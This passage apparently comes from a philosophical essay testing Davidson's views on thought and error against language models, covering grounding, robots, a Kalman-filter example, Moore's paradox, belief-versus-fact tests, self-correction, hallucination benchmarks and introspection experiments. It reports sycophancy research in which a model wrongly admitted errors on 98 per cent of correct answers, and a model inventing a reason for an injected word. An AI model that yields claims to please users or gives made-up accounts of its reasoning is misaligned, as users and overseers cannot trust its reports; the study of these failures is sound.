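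Names that a model invents are a problem for the comparison with libraries. Suppose a user asks a model to draw several shapes on a web page and name them. It calls a small green triangle "Velbo", and when she later asks it to move Velbo to the left, it moves the triangle. Nobody had called that triangle "Velbo" before, so the model cannot have copied the reference from its training text or from her request. A defender of Gopnik's view could say that the name gets its meaning from the words around it, or from the user once she adopts it. Lederman and Mahowald think that such answers become complicated and predict less than the simple alternative that the model has beliefs and intentions and meant to name the triangle. If having beliefs just means behaving in ways that beliefs explain well, the new names are evidence that models have them.

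Lederman and Mahowald count Davidson among the philosophers who hold this view of belief, but he used the missile to show that a useful explanation can be false. He found the beliefs that explain the missile's behavior in its engineers. Anyone who wants to explain the triangle's name without crediting the model with beliefs also has to find them elsewhere, which is hard because nobody at the company that built the model has heard of Velbo.

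The example also avoids part of Davidson's objection about history. The model made the triangle, named it and moved it, so its connection with the triangle does not depend on anyone else's description. But its understanding of what a triangle is still comes from other people's words and pictures. Davidson could accept that the model keeps track of this shape and still deny that it has the concept of a triangle, as he denied that animals have concepts just because they can tell things apart.

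### Cameras, tools and robot bodies

Goldstein and Levinstein think a causal chain from cats to a text-only model may be enough for the model to represent cats. Cats caused people to write about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a barometer gives information about a storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. So, in their view, representing a thing need not require direct contact with it.

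Davidson's account of triangulation is less favourable to language models. In 2001 he held that a thought is about the nearest cause that two creatures' responses share. When a person types "There's a cat on my desk" and a text-only model responds, the nearest cause they share is the sentence. Unlike people watching the news, the model did not first learn words for things it could see.

Lederman and Mahowald describe a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that human raters connect a model's words with the world during fine-tuning, because they pass on a standard of truth. This resembles Davidson's view that a teacher's corrections give a learner something to get wrong. But fine-tuning does not quite match Davidson's case, in which the teacher and learner both see the cow they are talking about. The rater has seen cows, while the model receives only her verdict on a sentence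 about them.

Many current models also take in images, and a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can produce similar internal activity in them. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore argue that some models lack senses but the technology does not rule them out. Images alone may not be enough, however. Hofweber and colleagues note that training a model on the pictures in comic books would not make it perceive anything, because those pictures are not connected with the world in the right way. A live camera showing the model's surroundings is different because its images can conflict with what the model's text would lead us to expect.

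Tools give a model another kind of contact with objects. When a coding agent runs a test, the result depends on the program, not on what anybody has written about it. The user and the agent can both open and change the file they are discussing, and the file helps cause what each of them does next. With files, then, a model already has some of the direct interaction that Davidson required. His argument doesn't require a thinker to start with any particular objects, as long as people can respond to them too, though he might have found it odd to start with files and get to cats later.

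Language models that control robots come closest to the machine that Davidson put in the interrogator's view in 1990. PaLM-E, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, connects a language model to a robot arm, and Google's Gemini Robotics models continue this work. When asked for a bag of potato chips from a counter, the robot can sort through the objects there and pick up the bag. An interrogator could move the bag behind some fruit, replace it with a box, or ask for something that is not there. The robot's responses would soon give her better evidence of what its words are connected with than any number of typed answers.

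Davidson would still ask whether an engineer had simply installed the connection. A robot that learned from many examples is different, because its past can make a later response wrong. Suppose every bag in its training was an empty one from a shop display. On Davidson's account of dogs and cogs, if a learner with that past had come to use words with meaning, it would be mistaken in applying the word it learned from those bags to a full one. But if people collected the examples and the robot's weights stay fixed once it is in the kitchen, others largely arranged its history. Davidson wanted a machine to learn from its own dealings with things, so a robot that kept learning while it worked would meet his condition better.

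A person and a robot that work together could also be treated as triangulating, since both respond to the bag on the counter and each can respond to what the other does about it. If the person reaches for a bag behind the one the robot has gripped, the robot may let go and turn to hers, which would show that it responds to her response and not only to spoken commands. But Davidson's fish, his lionesses and the bird that leads people to honey do this too, and he credited none of them with thought, because none of them has a language.

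A robot with a language model can at least exchange sentences with its partner about the object they share. If she asks for the full bag and it answers that both bags are empty, they can open the bags and see who is right. Davidson thought that such disagreements show that speakers understand they can be mistaken, but only if both really disagree. The robot and its partner disagree about the bags only if the robot's sentence means something to it. Otherwise, she has just received a useful signal, as she would from a scale that showed the bags' weight. Triangulation was supposed to explain how words come to have meaning, so we cannot assume when applying it that the robot's words already have meaning. Verheggen accepted this kind of circularity for people, whom we already regard as thinkers, but whether the robot is a thinker is in dispute.

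## Whether an artificial system can grasp that it is mistaken, 1994–2026

Suppose the kitchen robot says a bag is empty, and its partner opens the bag and finds it full. The robot replies, "You're right, I was mistaken." From a person, this would be good evidence that they have the idea of error. But the robot's language model learned from a vast amount of text in which people admit mistakes, so it might produce the sentence at the right moment without having the idea. To have it, the robot would need normative understanding, which means grasping a standard that its answers can meet or fail, not just giving answers that happen to conform to one.

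### Whose standard a machine fails

A machine can fail by its designers' purpose, by its training signal, or by a standard it applies to itself. The pigeons that learned about the red patch succeeded by the second standard but failed by the first, since they earned their food in training without learning what the trainers wanted.

Language models provide similar cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If the designers wanted true answers, the dates failed their purpose, but they did not necessarily fail by the standard of the training signal, the rewards and corrections that adjust a model's weights. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess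 at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

The same paper defines error mathematically. It divides the set X of plausible strings of text into a set E of errors and a set V of valid strings, so that X = E ∪ V. Any subset of X can serve as E, which makes the mathematics very general but also means that whoever chooses E sets the standard. The definition applies to a model even if the model doesn't treat any string as an error. Whether the three birthdays were wrong by a standard of the model's own depends on whether the model could take them to be wrong, and we can't determine that from the dates alone.

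### The robot and the wall

A much simpler machine shows what is at issue. A robot rolling down a corridor expects a wall 2.0 metres ahead. It stores a variance of 0.04 with this estimate, which means that such estimates are typically off by about 0.2 metres, the square root of 0.04. Its range sensor, which has the same variance, now gives a distance of 1.4 metres. A standard method called the Kalman filter combines the two numbers, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance:

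weight on the measurement = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5

new estimate = 2.0 + 0.5 × (1.4 − 2.0) = 1.7 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.5) × 0.04 = 0.02

The robot expected one distance, measured another and changed its estimate. But it is doubtful that this was surprise in Davidson's sense, because the formula for the new variance does not include the measurement. If the sensor had given exactly 2.0 metres, the variance would also have fallen to 0.02. The robot ends up just as confident when the measurement contradicts its expectation as when the two agree exactly, so the update merely replaces one figure with another, as in the clerk's ledger.

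An engineer can easily add a check. The gap between the estimate and the measurement has a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so a typical gap is about 0.28 metres. A gap of 0.6 metres is more than twice that and would occur only about three times in a hundred if both variances were right. The engineer could make the robot stop and measure again after any gap this large. If the sensor gives 1.4 metres again, the robot could raise the variance of all the distances on its map so that it relies on them less.

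This improved robot is a better candidate for surprise because it responds to the clash itself, looks for the source of the trouble and becomes more cautious about its own estimates. The robot only uses the variance as a weight, and it is the engineer who understands it as a measure of error, though one could say that the variance represents how wrong the robot tends to be. Davidson would also have objected to the word "expected". He argued that surprise cannot explain how we got the concept of objective truth, because a creature without that concept has no expectations to disappoint. Chalmers suggests a weaker vocabulary for such cases. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, and the robot has at least representations and goals of this kind.

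According to Davidson, people cannot compare their beliefs directly with the world, so the objection that the robot compares numbers only with other numbers, and never with the wall, applies equally to them. We learn about the world through our senses, and if we doubt one sensory report, more reports of the same kind do not help. So a better sensor would not give the robot what it lacks, and Davidson thought that it would need to talk with others.

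### Brandom's parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), considered a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but even a piece of iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting. Brandom held that the parrot lacks the concept of red because its words play no part in reasoning.

A woman who says "That's red" also commits herself to saying that the thing is coloured and that it is not green. If somebody asks how she knows, she can answer that it is scarlet, or that she saw it in daylight. If she learns that a red lamp was shining on it, she is no longer entitled to the claim and ought to withdraw it. Brandom called this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons, a phrase he borrowed from Wilfrid Sellars. Speakers keep track of their own and each other's commitments, and of which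 ones they are entitled to. On this account, a mistake is something that she and other speakers can hold against her.

A language model does much better than a parrot here. It can infer that a scarlet car is coloured, defend the claim that the car is red, and withdraw it on learning about the lamp. But people also withdraw claims for bad reasons, such as wanting to please. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models that had answered correctly whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. That model is long out of date, but the result shows why withdrawing a claim is not enough to show that a model grasps it is mistaken. On Brandom's account, a speaker who gives up every claim on request was never committed to any of them. We also have to test whether a model keeps a claim when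 the reason for giving it up is bad.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models understand what an assertion commits a speaker to, using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The researchers gave 12 models sentences of this kind about 200 subjects. Overall, the models ranked them as people do, as making less sense than ordinary sentences and more sense than contradictions. When a character named Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering and 40 if they did not.

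Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, what situation she could be in if she said a given sentence. The models' answers did not match. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that it is raining, but she believes that it isn't. The models answered that she would say only that it is not raining. Yet when asked what situation she could be in if she said Moore's sentence, they included this one. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent, and some models mentioned "Moore" in their reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

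This is close to the difference between knowing a rule and holding oneself to it. But a philosophy student would think of Moore too, and her answers might not be fully consistent either. The models were also judging Robin's assertions, so the experiment does not show how they treat their own.

### Other people's false beliefs

Anyone with the idea of error can distinguish what somebody believes from what is true. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on this distinction with 13,000 questions. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) gives an example from Zou. A user says she believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. The model corrects the myth instead of answering her question.

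Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that newer models, meaning GPT-4o of May 2024 and those released after it, judged whether statements were true with about 91 per cent accuracy. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a belief that a user stated in the first person if it was false, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that…", a false belief reduced newer models' accuracy by only 1.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for older models.

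Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that when a user asks a model whether the user believes something, the model often answers whether it is true. This is a more plausible explanation of the models' errors than that they grasp that Mary can be wrong but not that their user can. Nguyen and Salim gave ten models with public weights questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. When X was false, the models were right 48.3 per cent of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 80.7 per cent, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2 per cent. When users wrote "I seriously doubt that X", the pattern reversed, and the models did worse if X was a fact. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading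 closed models.

So these models can separate belief from fact, though they often fail to do it unprompted. That removes one reason for denying that they have the idea of error, but the beliefs in these tests are all other people's, and Davidson required a creature to grasp that it might itself be wrong. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models answering without reasoning first were right 95.0 per cent of the time about what a teammate knew and 99.7 per cent about the content of a teammate's false belief, but only 61.5 per cent about what they knew themselves. This is what one would expect of a system that had learned about mistakes as a subject without learning to recognise its own.

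### Finding one's own mistakes

A more direct test is to ask a model to review its own work, as Jie Huang and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4 solved 95.5 per cent of 200 school mathematics problems at its first attempt. When the researchers asked it to review its answers and correct any mistakes, its score fell to 91.5 per cent, and after a second review to 89.0 per cent, because it changed correct answers to wrong ones. When they used the answer key to make it revise only its wrong answers, its score rose to 97.5 per cent. GPT-4 could correct some mistakes once somebody else had found them, but was poor at finding them itself.

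Training can make a language model better at correcting its own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a version of Gemini two attempts at harder mathematics problems, with no outside information in between. Before the training, its accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. After the training, it rose from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. Reasoning models released since then often stop partway through a problem, write that a step is wrong and try another.

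Such a model no longer needs anyone to point out its mistake, but its training can still explain why it revises its answers, since it was rewarded for revisions that led to right ones. It may write "Wait, that's wrong" only because those words are useful before a second attempt, as stopping to measure again was useful to the robot in the corridor.

This explanation is incomplete, because to find a bad step in a new proof, a model has to respond to whether that step follows from the ones before it, and it gets no reward for that step while it is working. Rewards explain how the model acquired this ability, just as a teacher's marks help explain how a student acquired it, but they do not show that the ability is merely a habit of pleasing the marker. When a model correctly fixes a mistake without being prompted, that is therefore much better evidence of normative understanding than an apology.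 The evidence would be stronger still if the model also withdrew whatever else depended on the bad step.

When a coding agent runs a test that fails, it learns of its mistake from the world, as the robot did from the wall. Because this feedback makes correction more reliable, the correction is weaker evidence that the agent has a standard of its own.

### Guessing and declining

If a system grasped that it could be wrong, one might expect it to decline to answer when it did not know. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

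Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The lowest rate on the firm's list is 4 per cent, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which gets the most questions right, appears to guess far more readily. At maximum effort it answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is about 12 of the 21 per cent it does not answer correctly, a rate of about 57 per cent.

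A model with a lower rate can give less trustworthy answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 10/20, or 50 per cent. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 76, for a rate of 4/80, or 5 per cent. Yet one in nine of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with one in six of the second's. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

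A model that declines selectively discriminates between questions it can answer and questions it can't, but like Hampton's monkeys, it may only be responding to an internal cue. Frequent guessing is also weak evidence that a model lacks the idea of error. How readily it guesses depends partly on what its developers reward, and a gambler can guess freely while knowing she may be wrong.

### Reports of internal states

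A model that says it has made a mistake may not have judged that it did. Its training text includes many examples of people describing their thoughts, and Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can learn from these how to act introspective. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore looked for reports that depend on a model's actual states. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a word such as "bread", added it to the model's activity while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

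In another experiment, which bears more closely on error, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had added the activity for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, it tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the same activity after the forced reply did not have this effect. So the model was treating a word as right or wrong partly by what its earlier state had prepared it to say, and not only by whether the word was an odd reply.

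That is a kind of standard, and it comes from inside the model. But a slip of the tongue is not a false belief, because someone who says "bread" when she means "butter" has failed to say what she intended and may not believe anything false.

Later work suggests that the reports are shallower than they seem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen, detected up to 53.9 per cent of the injections, depending on where in the model they were made, but never named more than 13.9 per cent correctly. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection and naming to largely separate mechanisms, and reports that models can detect injections only after developers train them on pairs of better and worse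 answers.

Success on a task may also require less than it appears to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, the model did no better than chance, while a simple probe reading its activity was right 98.3 per cent of the time. By the end of pre-training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Since the information was already easy to extract early in training, learning to report it need not involve any general ability to examine one's own thinking. In eight other open models, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), reports of a similar interference were no more accurate than guesses, although probes could detect it.

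By contrast, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that in some models, a description of a learned preference and the behaviour it describes have a common internal cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access "mixed".

The successes and failures matter less to Davidson's question than they may seem to. A thermometer could accurately report its own state without any idea that the state might be false. People are often wrong about why they did something, yet they still have beliefs and grasp that a belief can be mistaken. Davidson did not require people to know how they came to believe something.

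### Learning the words from people

All this evidence is hard to interpret because words such as "mistake", "I thought" and "actually" are common in the text that models learn from, and some of what people do with these words can be learned from text alone. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared people with 41 language models on stories about characters who might be mistaken about where an object was. A verb such as "thinks" made both people and models more likely to attribute a false belief, and the effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models. But whether the character really knew where the object was affected people much more than it affected the models.

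But children also learn the vocabulary of error from other people. If learning the words this way showed that a speaker lacked the idea of error, nobody would have it. Davidson could hardly object to speakers learning the words from others, since he held that the idea itself can come only from communication.

The reply is right about where the idea may come from, but a child's words are better evidence than a model's that the speaker has it. A three-year-old who says "I thought it was a cow" has heard few sentences like it, and probably none about this animal in this field, so she is unlikely to say it at the right moment without understanding it. A model has processed an immense number of such sentences, and its training selects for producing them at the right moment, so the same remark from a model is weaker evidence of understanding. The child also learned the words while looking at cows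 with someone who corrected her, whereas a text-only model learned them from records of other people's corrections.

Evidence that does not rest on familiar words would help. Suppose a coding agent's program for calculating wages passes the only test its user wrote. The agent then notices that the test is faulty and that the program pays people for 29 February every year. It reports the mistake, withdraws two earlier conclusions that relied on the program, and keeps a third that did not. The program had passed the test and the user was satisfied, so the agent has judged its work by a standard other than the test or the user's satisfaction.

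A sceptic can answer that developers reward honesty in general, so the agent is still conforming to its training. But parents also praise children for admitting what they did wrong, and we don't conclude that a child has no standard of her own, partly because she can come to think that her parents praised her for the wrong thing. A model can likewise argue, sometimes correctly, that the people who rated its answer were mistaken. Davidson would ask whether "mistaken" means anything to the model, and he would look for the answer in what the model had learned from its own dealings with people and things.
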